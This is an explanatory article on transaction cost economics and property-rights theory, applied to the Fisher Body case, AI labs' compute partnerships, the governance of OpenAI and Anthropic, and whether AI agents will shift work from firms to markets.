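# Transaction cost economics and the governance and boundaries of AI firms

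## What is transaction cost economics, and why do firms exist?

Transaction cost economics explains why firms do some work themselves and buy other work from outside. A transaction cost is the cost of arranging an exchange, which includes finding a partner, bargaining, writing the contract, and then checking and enforcing it. Economists who use the theory compare these costs across different ways of organising a piece of work and expect the cheapest to prevail. The British economist Ronald Coase began the subject with *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). From 1971, the American economist Oliver Williamson developed it into a testable theory. Coase won the Nobel prize in economics in 1991, and Williamson won it in 2009.

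Transaction cost economics is usually applied to the choice between making and buying. A carmaker can press its own body panels or order them, and an AI company can build a data centre or rent one. Economists call it vertical integration when a firm does in-house a stage of production that it could buy from a supplier. In *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries*, a survey of the evidence, Lafontaine and Slade (2007) calculated that transactions within American firms are worth roughly as much as transactions on American markets.

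### The cost of using prices

Economists in the 1930s described an economy in which prices coordinate production without anyone in charge. When wages rise in one trade, workers move into it until the difference disappears. Coase pointed out that this description fails inside a firm, where a workman moves from department Y to department X because someone ordered him to, regardless of relative prices. Borrowing a phrase from the economist D. H. Robertson, Coase called firms "islands of conscious power". If prices can coordinate production, it is odd that firms exist.

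Coase answered that using market prices has a cost. A buyer has to find out the relevant prices, then negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. One long contract saves some of that bargaining, but the longer it runs, the less the buyer knows about what he will want, so he would rather agree on the general terms now and settle the details later. An employment contract allows this because the worker agrees, for a certain pay, to obey the employer's directions within certain limits. Coase thought this mattered more for labour than for goods, because a buyer of goods can usually state the main items in advance.

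Coase also considered rival explanations for why firms exist. One was that some people might like taking orders, but he suspected that more people want to be their own master. The economist Frank Knight had attributed firms to uncertainty. In his account, confident people with good judgment take on risk by guaranteeing other people's wages, and in return they direct those people's work. Coase replied that people with good judgment can sell advice, or buy goods for future delivery as merchants do, without directing anybody. He accepted that a sales tax makes firms larger, because it applies to market exchanges but not to the same transfers inside a firm, though he found it hard to believe that such measures had brought firms into existence.

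This raises the opposite question of why one giant firm does not produce everything. Coase answered that a firm grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as carrying it out on the open market or organising it in another firm. This limits a firm's size only if inside costs rise as it grows, and he offered three reasons why they might. Each additional transaction may cost management more to organise than the one before. Managers with more to oversee may put people and materials to the wrong uses. And a large firm may have to pay more for some of what it needs, because small firms have attractions of their own; some writers of the time held that able men preferred running a small business to heading a department in a big one. Coase expected organising costs and mistakes to increase as a firm's activities became farther apart and more varied, and as price changes became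 more likely.

The rule also applies to new technology. Coase wrote that the telephone and the telegraph tend to enlarge firms by lowering the cost of organising work at a distance, and that better managerial technique has the same effect. He qualified this in a footnote, noting that most inventions change both the cost of organising and the cost of using the market, so their effect on the size of firms depends on which changes more. If the telephone lowers the cost of using the market more than the cost of organising, firms get smaller.

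### Which transactions go where

Coase explained why firms exist in general, but he gave no way to predict which transactions a given firm would keep inside, and for a long time nobody else did either. Anyone could claim to explain an arrangement after the fact by pointing to some transaction cost. Williamson (2009) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, that the idea had earned a "well deserved bad name" for this reason. His remedy was to identify the features of a transaction that make market dealing expensive, and use them to predict which transactions a firm would keep inside.

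He started from what the social scientist Herbert Simon called bounded rationality, the idea that people try to decide well but cannot foresee or work out everything. Any contract for something complicated is therefore incomplete, because it does not say what should happen in every situation. Many of the gaps are harmless, and the parties fill them in as they go.

Opportunism makes gaps in a contract dangerous. It means pursuing one's own interest with guile, for example by hiding information or breaking the spirit of a deal. Williamson thought most people do what they say most of the time, largely out of routine. Opportunism becomes a problem when something unforeseen happens and a lot of money depends on how the parties handle it. Going to court is expensive, and a judge may know less about the facts than either side.

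A firm that feels cheated can leave if it has another partner to turn to. Leaving is harder when asset specificity is high, meaning that an investment loses much of its value if it must be moved to another use or partner. A buyer may have a dozen bidders to choose from before signing a contract, but once the winner has installed tools that fit only that buyer's product, the two are largely stuck with each other. Either can then attempt a hold-up, using the other's sunk, specific investment to force better terms.

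The argument holds only if all of these conditions are present. A complete and enforceable contract would protect specific investments. Honest partners could fill the gaps in an incomplete contract in good faith, and partners with generic equipment could take their business elsewhere.

Williamson's main prediction is therefore that firms will buy on the market where assets are generic, and will bring the work inside where assets are highly specific and serious surprises are likely, so that one boss can settle disputes and order everybody to adapt. Hierarchy also has drawbacks. A division that gets its costs reimbursed has less reason to economise than an independent supplier that keeps what it earns, and a parent company cannot credibly promise to interfere with a division only when doing so brings a net gain. Long-term contracts with safeguards lie between market and hierarchy, as do joint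 ventures, in which the parties share ownership. Specificity is partly a design choice, since a supplier can often choose a more standard product that more customers could use, at some loss of performance for the intended customer.

### A data centre that nobody builds

Hold-up can do harm even if it never happens, as an invented example shows. Suppose a data centre costs $10bn to build. It is worth $14bn to one AI lab, whose needs it fits, and $5bn to anyone else. Building it would create $4bn of value, but the builder and the lab cannot contract for a binding price beforehand and must bargain after it is built.

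By then the $10bn is gone and has no bearing on the talks. If they fail, the builder sells to someone else for $5bn. If they succeed, the two sides together are better off by 14 − 5 = $9bn. Lafontaine and Slade use a standard bargaining rule under which each party receives what it would get without a deal, plus half of the gain from making one. The builder then gets

5 + (14 − 5)/2 = $9.5bn,

which is half a billion less than the cost. A builder who sees this coming never starts, and the lab goes without a data centre for which it would gladly have paid $11bn or $12bn.

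If the building were less specialised, so that other customers would pay $8bn for it, the builder would get 8 + (14 − 8)/2 = $11bn and go ahead. If the outside value is *v* billion dollars, the builder receives (14 + *v*)/2 and breaks even at *v* = 6. The building's cost and its value to the lab are the same in both cases, so the builder's decision changes only because it could get more from other customers if the lab walked away.

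The parties could avoid this problem in several ways. They could fix a price between $10bn and $14bn in advance, if both trusted a court to enforce it and could describe the building well enough. The lab could pay half a billion or more up front. Or the lab could build the data centre itself. Even if it wasted $2bn on construction, it would still be $2bn better off than with no data centre. The result also depends on the even split. A builder who bargained harder and secured five-ninths of the gain would recover the full $10bn. Real deals for compute, meaning the chips and data centres on which AI models are trained and run, include protections that this example leaves out.

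### Ownership as control

Williamson's account does not fully explain why buying a supplier should stop people from behaving opportunistically, since the same people still work there. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart offered an explanation, now known as property-rights theory, in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986). They distinguished the specific rights that a contract lists from the residual rights that cover everything else. The owner of an asset holds its residual control rights, and so can decide anything about it that the contract does not cover. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, illustrated this with a power plant that sits next to a coal mine. Ten years into their contract, the coal's ash content turns out to matter, and the contract does not mention ash. The mine's owner can demand a high price for cleaner coal, because fetching coal from elsewhere would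 be very expensive. A plant owner who had bought the mine could order the cleaner coal and dismiss a manager who refused. But the mine's manager would then need permission to try out an idea for running the mine better, and would expect her new boss to take part of the proceeds, so she would put less effort into having ideas. Grossman and Hart concluded that one firm should buy another when the purchase strengthens the buyer's reasons to invest by more than it weakens those of the acquired firm's manager.

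Williamson worried mostly about haggling and failures to adapt after the contract is under way. In the Grossman–Hart model, the bargaining itself wastes nothing, and the loss comes entirely from investments that people hold back beforehand, as with the data centre. Hart also concluded that an owner controls things rather than people, so buying the mine achieves little if only its present manager can run it. Hart later turned to other work. A VoxEU column on his 2016 Nobel prize attributes the change to an argument by the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, who questioned whether unforeseen events must leave damaging gaps in a contract when the parties can at least foresee their possible gains and losses.

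### How well the theory has tested

To test the main prediction, researchers measure specificity and check whether firms are more likely to make the more specific items themselves. Public data rarely include such a measure, so most researchers have asked managers, for instance to rate how specialised a part is from 1 to 10. Others use a physical fact, such as whether a power station stands at the mouth of the mine that supplies it. The table gives the findings that Lafontaine and Slade collected for each kind of specificity. "Significant" means that chance alone would produce so strong a result less than one time in twenty.

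| Kind of specificity | What ties the parties together | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Physical capital | Tools or equipment that suit one partner's product | Five studies, all towards more integration, three significant |
| Human capital | Training or know-how worth most in one relationship | Seven studies: six significant towards more integration, one significant towards less |
| Dedicated assets | Capacity that exists for one buyer's orders | Three studies, all towards more integration, two significant |
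| Site | Neighbouring plants | Three studies, with one significant result, towards more integration |
| Temporal | Inputs that must arrive on schedule | Four studies, all towards more integration, three significant |

The industries range from aerospace, cars and naval shipbuilding to chemicals and trucking. In most studies, firms also integrated more when inputs were more complex or conditions more uncertain, both of which make it harder to write a complete contract. One exception comes from British manufacturing, where firms were less likely to absorb suppliers that did a lot of research and development. Lafontaine and Slade called the weight of the evidence "overwhelming" and found almost no significant result against the theory in dealings between manufacturers and their suppliers. Williamson, who was assessing his own theory, counted more than 800 tests by 2006 and said they broadly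 supported it.

This evidence may be somewhat weaker than its uniformity suggests. Lafontaine and Slade suspected that papers confirming a theory may be easier to publish. Most of the studies compare firms at a single point in time, and managers who choose to integrate may also choose the features that researchers treat as causes of integration. The theory predicts that specificity does harm only where contracts have gaps. Few researchers tested the two together, but those who did found support for the prediction. The larger problem is that a correlation between specialised parts and in-house production does not show why firms make those parts themselves. A firm may keep specialised work in-house because it is better at that work than anyone else. This view is common in management research, which Lafontaine and Slade left out of their survey.

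There is less evidence on property-rights theory, because few researchers have tested it directly. Where its predictions differ from Williamson's, the evidence on manufacturers and suppliers mostly goes against it. The evidence from retailing and franchising is more favourable. The more a shop's success depends on the effort of the person running it, the more often the parent company leaves that person independent. This fits the idea that ownership gives people a reason to invest in a business, and it is hard to reconcile with a theory in which specific investments always favour integration.

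### General Motors and Fisher Body

Because it is hard to infer motive from statistics, economists have relied heavily on one story from the car industry, which Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian told in 1978. In 1919 General Motors (GM) signed a ten-year contract to buy closed car bodies from a supplier, Fisher Body, at cost plus 17.6%. Demand for closed cars then shot up. According to Klein, Fisher exploited the pricing formula by using too much labour and placing its plants far from GM's, since it could add 17.6% to every wage and freight bill. GM ended the hold-up in 1926 by buying Fisher Body.

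Coase had considered this kind of explanation long before. In a letter of March 1932, he reasoned that a supplier with specialised equipment risks having its only customer force down the price, and that the customer might avoid the problem by making the product itself. Businessmen then told him that contracts could deal with the risk, for example by having the customer buy the equipment and leave it in the supplier's plant. He also visited A. O. Smith, a Milwaukee maker of car frames whose main customer was GM and whose machinery was largely specific to GM's cars. The two firms worked together well for decades without merging.

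After examining the Fisher case with a research assistant, Coase (2000) concluded in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* that "there was no holdup." He showed that GM had owned 60% of Fisher since 1919 and bought only the remaining 40% in 1926. All eight body plants that Fisher built between 1922 and 1925 were near GM factories. By 1924 three of the Fisher brothers sat on GM's board and its executive committee, which would be odd if they were exploiting the company. Coase found no evidence of deliberately inefficient production, which would also have hurt Fisher's sales to other carmakers.

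Coase's evidence on the location of the plants is hard to answer. His evidence on ownership is weaker than GM's 60% stake suggests, because the 1919 agreement put GM's Fisher shares in a trust whose trustees had to act unanimously, and Fisher named half of them. GM therefore held most of the shares without the control that normally comes with them, and Coase acknowledged that Fisher could operate for five years essentially as an independent firm. The two companies also came into conflict. Coase described a dispute from late 1925 by drawing on Freeland's (2000) study of the historical records, *Creating Holdup Through Vertical Integration*. GM wanted a new body plant in Flint, next to its assembly plant, while the Fishers wanted to expand in Detroit. The takeover settled the matter in GM's favour.

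Other scholars have explained the merger without appealing to hold-up. *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (2006), a blog post, lists two of their explanations: integration helped the companies learn from each other, and it improved coordination of production and inventories. On this view, the 1919 contract had protected GM well enough.

By 2006 Coase was calling the hold-up a tale that "never happened", a charge that Klein repeats and disputes in *Ben Klein's Reply to Coase* (2007). In *Asset specificity and holdups*, Klein (2009) conceded that all the new plants of 1922–24 stood beside GM's, but argued that a supplier can gain from a threat without carrying it out. Fisher could threaten not to build next door, win better terms, and then build there anyway.

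Alfred Sloan, GM's president from 1923, testified that Fisher had been unwilling to put capital into plants beside GM's. GM paid for the one at Tarrytown, New York, and in 1922 the two companies agreed that it would be better for GM to own such plants and lease them to Fisher. Coase regarded this as normal practice, the same arrangement that businessmen had described to him in 1932. On Klein's reasoning, it could equally be a concession that Fisher extracted through its reluctance to invest. Either way, the company that most needed a plant in that location ended up owning it four years before the merger, which is close to what Grossman and Hart's theory predicts.

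## What does the theory explain about AI companies' compute deals and ownership?

AI developers need more compute than most of them could buy, so they get much of it from cloud companies, which rent out computing power from their own data centres. Microsoft supplies OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, while Amazon and Google supply Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Each supplier also owns part of its customer. Transaction cost economics can explain these arrangements if the investments behind them buy assets that would be worth much less outside the partnership.

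### How specific is compute?

Standard AI chips, which come mostly from Nvidia, are easy to redeploy. The best public evidence for this is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), for which staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, a competition regulator, obtained internal documents from all five companies. One of the cloud companies expected at least to recover its outlay if its partner ran out of money, because it could resell the capacity or use it itself. In the data-centre example above, the outside value would then be at least the cost of building, so the builder would not be exposed to hold-up.

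A lab depends more on its cloud provider when it uses the provider's custom chips. Amazon and Google each design AI chips that customers can use only through the designer's own cloud, and Amazon's programming tools for its chips don't work with any others. A lab that relies on these chips has to replace them if it changes clouds. Even an ordinary change of cloud is slow. A July 2019 deal required OpenAI to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and FTC staff found signs in OpenAI's public code that the move was still under way 17 months later.

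Sites and power connections cannot move, but new tenants can move in, so how specific these assets are to one tenant depends on demand. In late 2023 developers were waiting months to rent AI chips from the big clouds, so an owner who lost one tenant could have found another. In a slump the same building might stand half empty, just when a struggling lab would most want to renegotiate its rent. Builders therefore have reason to seek protection against this even during a shortage.

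### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. By 2020, Microsoft had built a supercomputer for OpenAI's sole use, designed specifically to train its models. The companies wrote a long-term contract with safeguards instead of one buying the other. Williamson placed this arrangement between market and hierarchy.

Most of the safeguards make sense as protection for somebody's investment. Exclusivity kept OpenAI's business in the data centres that Microsoft was building for it. Spending commitments also kept business with the investor, because labs agreed to spend a large part of a cloud company's investment on that company's services. Equity gave Microsoft a share in OpenAI's gains, so it had less reason to press OpenAI for better terms. Microsoft also obtained a licence to OpenAI's technology. In November 2023 its chief executive,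 Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". A partner with such a good fallback is hard to hold up, and can also demand better terms for itself.

The licence, however, covered only technology that preceded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's own board would decide when AGI had been achieved. A court would have struggled to apply the definition, since a system might outperform most lawyers and programmers but be unable to do a plumber's job. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, because it could then keep its most valuable models to itself, while Microsoft had reason to dispute the declaration. In economists' terms, the contract was incomplete, and the right to declare AGI worked much like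 a residual control right.

Microsoft and OpenAI tried several times to fix the problem. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that they had privately agreed to define AGI as systems capable of generating about $100bn in profits. Profits are easier to measure than intelligence, although the companies could still dispute whether a system was "capable of" generating them. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, so that a neutral party would judge the claim instead of an interested one. Six months later, Microsoft (2026) announced new terms under which the revenue share no longer depended on AGI.

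| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute | Microsoft gives up its right of first refusal; OpenAI orders a further $250bn of Azure services | Microsoft remains the "primary" cloud partner |
| Where OpenAI sells its models | Access for software developers only through Azure until AGI | Any cloud, though products normally launch first on Azure |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | To 2032, including models after AGI; exclusive until AGI | To 2032, no longer exclusive |
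| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | To 2030, up to a total cap, whatever OpenAI's technical progress |

Dates and a sum of money are much easier to check than the arrival of AGI. Under the 2025 terms, Microsoft's right to OpenAI's confidential research methods ends when the panel verifies AGI or in 2030, whichever comes first. The companies did not mention that right in April, so this part of the clause may still apply.

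The renegotiations also show how bargaining works when each side needs something from the other. In the October agreement, Microsoft supported a restructuring that OpenAI wanted and received a longer licence and the $250bn order. Microsoft appears to have received these terms in exchange for its consent, though both companies described the agreement as a way to give each other more freedom.

The end of exclusivity is harder to explain. If exclusivity was meant to protect Microsoft's investment, one would expect it to tighten as the sums grew, but OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's clouds before April 2026 (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). The public terms fit two explanations. The first, which is consistent with the theory, is that a firm order protects a builder more directly than exclusivity does, and Microsoft could easily find other users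 while compute was scarce. The second is that OpenAI wanted more compute than Microsoft would build.

By then the two companies depended on each other. Microsoft received $24.1bn from its commercial agreement with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. That was perhaps 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue, and OpenAI owed it another $6bn at the end of June. Microsoft has since looked for alternatives of its own. It has invested in Anthropic, and in June 2026 it released seven models from its own AI division.

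### Many suppliers, or none

Anthropic instead spread its purchases across several suppliers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in April 2026 it committed to spend more than $100bn on Amazon's cloud over ten years, after earlier agreeing to buy several gigawatts of capacity from Google and the chip company Broadcom. A customer with several suppliers can threaten to move its next order, which limits what any one of them can demand. The drawback is the work of running models on several kinds of chip.

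Anthropic's suppliers protect themselves through shares in the company and detailed contracts. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% after the company's stock-market flotation in November 2026. The chipmaker AMD had agreed to buy up to $5bn of Anthropic stock in stages, as its chips reached delivery and deployment milestones. Broadcom supplies equipment and has offered to lend Anthropic money towards the rent. Amazon's and Google's stakes carry no vote on general matters. They bring a share of the profits without residual control, so they are not a step towards vertical integration in Grossman and Hart's sense. Any power the suppliers have comes from their contracts, which govern when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it misses the rent. Zinner found no evidence in the contract terms that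 any supplier had used them to put pressure on Anthropic.

Google designs chips, runs data centres and trains its Gemini models itself. Its parent company, Alphabet, planned in April 2026 to spend $180bn to $190bn on capital investment that year, according to the Miami Herald. Williamson's theory implies that one firm should do all three activities if the chips, data centres and models are highly specific to each other. But Google also rents its chips to Anthropic, whose models compete directly with Gemini, so the chips cannot be very specific to Google's own models.

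SpaceX merged in February 2026 with xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, putting data centres and a lab in one firm. Yet Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25bn a month through 2029 to use its AI supercomputers. That deal would make no sense if a supercomputer were worth much less to other labs than to its owner's. The need to own specialised machines rather than rent them was therefore probably not a major reason for the merger.

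### Capital, speed and market power

A shortage of capital explains at least as much about these deals as asset specificity does. Anthropic has commitments of roughly $900bn, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and about $71bn of that falls due within a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total it had raised before its flotation at $141bn. A lab in that position could not own all its data centres even if the theory favoured ownership. Early on, when labs had little revenue, shares were one of the few things they could offer in exchange for compute. The shortage of capital therefore also explains why cloud companies own parts of labs and why labs rarely own cloud companies.

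In 2023, a long commitment could also get a buyer servers sooner, whatever protection it gave the builder. A developer told reporters that year that nobody could get AI servers without an existing contract or payment in advance.

A third explanation is market power. FTC staff worried that labs had few suppliers and might have accepted longer commitments than they wanted because investment and compute came as a package. Some motives in the internal documents are unrelated to protecting an investment. One cloud company wanted to keep a major lab from training its models solely on a competitor's chips. Another saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models could compete. The staff drew no conclusion about whether anyone had broken the law.

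The theory explains the details of these contracts, including spending commitments, staged payments and the trouble over AGI, better than it explains the choice to rent. A fall in demand for compute would be a stronger test, because builders could no longer count on scarcity to protect their relationship-specific investments and would have to depend on their contracts.

### Why a nonprofit might reassure people

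Contracts between a lab and its suppliers do not help people outside the deal who want the lab to be careful. A theory of ownership by the American legal scholar Henry Hansmann bears on their problem. *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) argues that some services come mainly from nonprofits because buyers cannot check what they are getting. For example, a donor who pays a charity to feed people abroad will not see whether the food arrives. The owners of an ordinary company could deliver less and keep the difference. A nonprofit may earn a surplus and pay salaries, but it may not distribute profits to the people who control it, so they have less to gain from cheating.

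Hansmann later widened this into a general account in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996). A firm's investors, workers, customers or suppliers could own it. The owners bear the costs of supervising managers and agreeing among themselves, and the other groups bear the costs of protecting themselves by contract. Hansmann expected ownership to go to whichever group makes the total of these costs lowest. Investors often become the owners because they mostly want the same thing. Where customers are badly exposed but too scattered to run a firm, a nonprofit, which has no owners, may have the lowest total cost.

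Safety looks like such a case. Customers cannot easily tell whether a lab tested a model thoroughly or ignored a warning, and a lab under competitive pressure saves time and money by doing less. Many of the people at risk are not customers. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's explanation of its own structure, relies on this second point. Its argument is that suppliers and customers can negotiate terms that reflect their costs, but the general public has no contract through which to do so.

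The nonprofit form has two weaknesses for an AI company. It removes the profit motive but does not make the people in charge competent or wise. It also prevents the company from selling shares, which is a severe handicap in a business that needs hundreds of billions of dollars.

### OpenAI's promise and its revisions

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 the nonprofit created a company beneath it that could take outside investment but capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and Microsoft's share of the profits was reportedly capped at $92bn. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company and was chosen without any say from investors. Below the caps, investors wanted profit as usual, so the structure kept Hansmann's restriction on distributing profits only for extreme success,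 the case that worried the founders most.

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any OpenAI employees who wished to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

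The directors had the legal right to do what they did. But as Hart had argued, an owner controls things rather than people, and Microsoft also had the computers and a licence to the technology. That same week, Nadella made his remark about OpenAI disappearing. Many employees had a financial interest in the outcome too, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86bn. The nonprofit form had kept the profit motive away from the board, but the board depended on staff and a supplier who both had large financial stakes.

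The board was partly responsible for the failure. It gave staff and the public little explanation, and it did not say that safety was at issue. Directors with clear evidence of a danger might have kept more of the staff on their side.

The second test began in December 2024, when OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' returns. The nonprofit would have kept shares but lost control. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. The restructuring, completed that October, removed the profit caps and left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of the shares and Microsoft with about 27%. The foundation appoints the company's directors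 and can remove them.

OpenAI's defenders reply that it could not have raised the money it needed under the old rules. They have a good case, since OpenAI raised $122bn in a single round in early 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). They can also argue that the foundation did well from the exchange. The foundation's 26% was worth about $130bn at the valuation Microsoft gave for its own stake, and if OpenAI is moderately successful, an ordinary shareholding probably pays more than whatever is left after investors reach their caps. If OpenAI is extremely successful, the shareholding pays far less than the foundation would have received under the caps, which OpenAI had promised for that case.

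The 2019 structure did not hold as a commitment once it became expensive to keep. The attorneys general, outsiders with legal powers and no shares, did much to preserve what survived of it. The foundation formally controls the company, but at the time of the restructuring nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company board they were supposed to oversee.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

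Anthropic's shareholders may earn unlimited profits, but the company tries to separate profit from control of its board. It is a public benefit corporation, but its managers thought this form was too weak alone, because it permits directors to consider the public without making them answerable to it. In 2023 the company therefore gave a special class of stock to a trust with five trustees who have no financial interest in Anthropic. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Their stock pays nothing but lets them elect and remove some of the directors, at first one of five and now four of seven.

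Shareholders elect directors to the other three seats. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its flotation, describes a single share that gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of that vote. The founders can therefore fill three seats and the Trust four. A single vacancy can remove the Trust's majority. In October 2026, one of the Trust's seats had been empty since a director resigned in May, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted that the chief executive had the casting vote in a tie.

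Anthropic also allowed large enough majorities of stockholders to change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company defended this by saying that the Trust is an experiment and may need correcting, and it made the required majorities rise as the Trust gained power. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details, and so had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. loops found no such override in the company's charter from before it went public, and supposed that it must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

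Mowshowitz concluded from the later filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Amazon and Google have no votes. This gives some protection against suppliers and outside investors, but it gives managers and staff a formal way to prevail, much as a similar coalition did against OpenAI's board in 2023. Anthropic's founders and employees may care about the mission as much as any trustee does, but they also have a great deal of money at stake. Each founder holds about 240 million shares, worth some $20bn at the offer price, although all seven have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings.

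The balance could shift toward the Trust over time. The founders' share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiry date (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic after that, but sees it as a body more for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Its first five trustees included Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. The four in office in October 2026 were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

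## Will AI agents shift work from firms to markets?

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal through many steps on someone's behalf. It can compare suppliers, negotiate prices and check deliveries against orders, and tasks like these make up much of what Coase meant by the cost of using the market. If AI agents do them cheaply, firms may start to buy things they now make. But AI agents can also schedule and supervise work inside a firm, so a firm's boundary could move either way. Economists asked the same question about computers forty years ago and have since collected much evidence.

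### The prediction of 1986

In *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies*, Malone, Yates and Benjamin (1986) predicted that information technology would move economic activity from firms towards markets. They argued that an outside supplier can usually produce more cheaply because it shares its equipment among many customers. But buying from outsiders takes more coordination, since the buyer has to gather information about suppliers and guard against opportunism. Computers lower coordination costs in both firms and markets, and markets benefit more because they need more coordination.

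Suppose a firm can make a part for $100 and spend $10 on coordination, or buy it for $90 and spend $25 on coordination. Making it costs $110 and buying it costs $115, so the firm makes it. If computers halve both coordination costs, making it costs $105 and buying it costs $102.50, so the firm buys it instead. The result can differ if the two coordination costs fall in different proportions. If the technology cut the cost of coordination to $1 for making the part but only to $20 for buying it, the firm would still make it, because making it would cost $101 and buying it $110. In his footnote on inventions, Coase left open which of the two costs would fall further.

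Malone and his co-authors also expected technology to weaken two of the reasons for keeping work in-house. Flexible machinery would make it cheaper to tailor a product to one buyer, and electronic links would make it cheaper to send a supplier a complicated product description. Their most striking evidence was that, with computerised reservation systems, travel agents' share of airline bookings rose from 35% to 70%, at the expense of the airlines' own sales departments.

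The airlines also showed that whoever runs an electronic market can bias it in their own favour. United's first system let travel agents book only United flights. American Airlines then built one that covered every airline but listed American's flights first, and United soon did the same. Other airlines and the regulator eventually forced both companies to remove the bias. Malone and colleagues expected electronic markets in other industries to move from biased to unbiased too, and thought "automated buyers' agents" might follow, choosing flights by each traveller's rules about price, timing and window seats.

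### What happened to firms that bought computers

Brynjolfsson, Malone, Gurbaxani and Kambil tested part of the prediction in *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (1994), using data on broad sectors of the American economy. In sectors that invested more in computers, the average firm later became smaller, and the decline was greatest two to three years after the investment. That delay makes it less likely that firms bought computers because they were already shrinking. The results do not show that firms outsourced work, because average firm size also falls when many small companies start up.

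Hitt (1999), in *Information Technology and Firm Boundaries*, got closer to the question by measuring vertical integration and diversification (the number of industries a firm operates in) for individual firms. A firm that stays out of an unrelated industry doesn't need to buy that industry's product, so diversification should depend only on the cost of running things inside the firm. Together, the two measures can show which costs computers reduced.

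| What computers make cheaper | Vertical integration | Diversification |
|---|---|---|
| Only dealing with outsiders | Falls | No change |
| Both, but dealing with outsiders more | Falls | Rises |
| Both, but running the firm more | Rises | Rises |
| Neither | No change | No change |

The data covered 549 large firms from 1987 to 1994. Hitt counted a firm as vertically integrated if it had sites in industries that supply one another, such as steel and cars. Firms might buy computers because they had outsourced work, so Hitt estimated the effect in each direction separately, using outside influences such as the price of computers. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely firms differ) in a firm's use of computers went with a fall of 0.74 standard deviations in vertical integration. Diversification rose, though the evidence was weaker. The results fit the second row of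 the table. Less integrated firms also bought more computers, so the effect ran in both directions.

Average vertical integration in the same data hardly changed over the eight years, although Hitt's figures imply that firms' computing equipment was growing by 20% to 30% a year after adjusting for prices. Either something else was pushing firms to integrate, or computers had a smaller effect than the estimate suggests. Hitt's index is also crude, because it records which industries a firm takes part in but not how much it does in each. A carmaker that closed half its steel mills and bought the steel instead would get the same score as before.

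More recent evidence on firm size points the other way. According to ProMarket, an economics publication, American companies have been getting bigger on average, and the four largest firms' share of a typical retail industry rose from 30% in the 1990s to above 40% in the 2010s. In later work with Wang Jin and Xiupeng Wang, Brynjolfsson found that American firms that spent more on information technology per worker between 2004 and 2013 tended to be larger. One possible reason is that a firm can build a good way of working into software and copy it to every branch at little cost.

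Large firms may also be the ones that can afford the best technology. Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues address this problem in *IT, Firm Size, and Concentration* by using the share of an industry's workers who sit at desks to help predict spending on technology. Desk workers are more likely to use computers, and the share does not depend on any one firm's success. The method is sound only if desk work does not affect firm size in any other way.

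The newer result is compatible with Hitt's, because a firm can grow while becoming less integrated. A retailer, for example, might open a thousand shops while handing its deliveries and cleaning to contractors. Employee counts and sales are therefore poor measures of how AI agents affect the boundary of the firm, and it would be better to measure what firms buy from each other.

### Two uses for a truck's computer

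The most informative evidence comes from American trucking, where economists could separate two effects of the on-board computers that companies installed from the late 1980s. Some features recorded how a driver drove, and others helped dispatchers decide where to send each truck.

Baker and Hubbard's *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* examines how adopting on-board computers between 1987 and 1997 affected whether shippers used their own trucks or hired a carrier. Features that improved drivers' incentives moved hauls towards shippers' own trucks, while features that improved the use of trucks moved hauls towards hired carriers. The second effect makes sense because a carrier with many customers can fill an emptied truck with another customer's goods, so it gains more than a single shipper from knowing where its trucks are.

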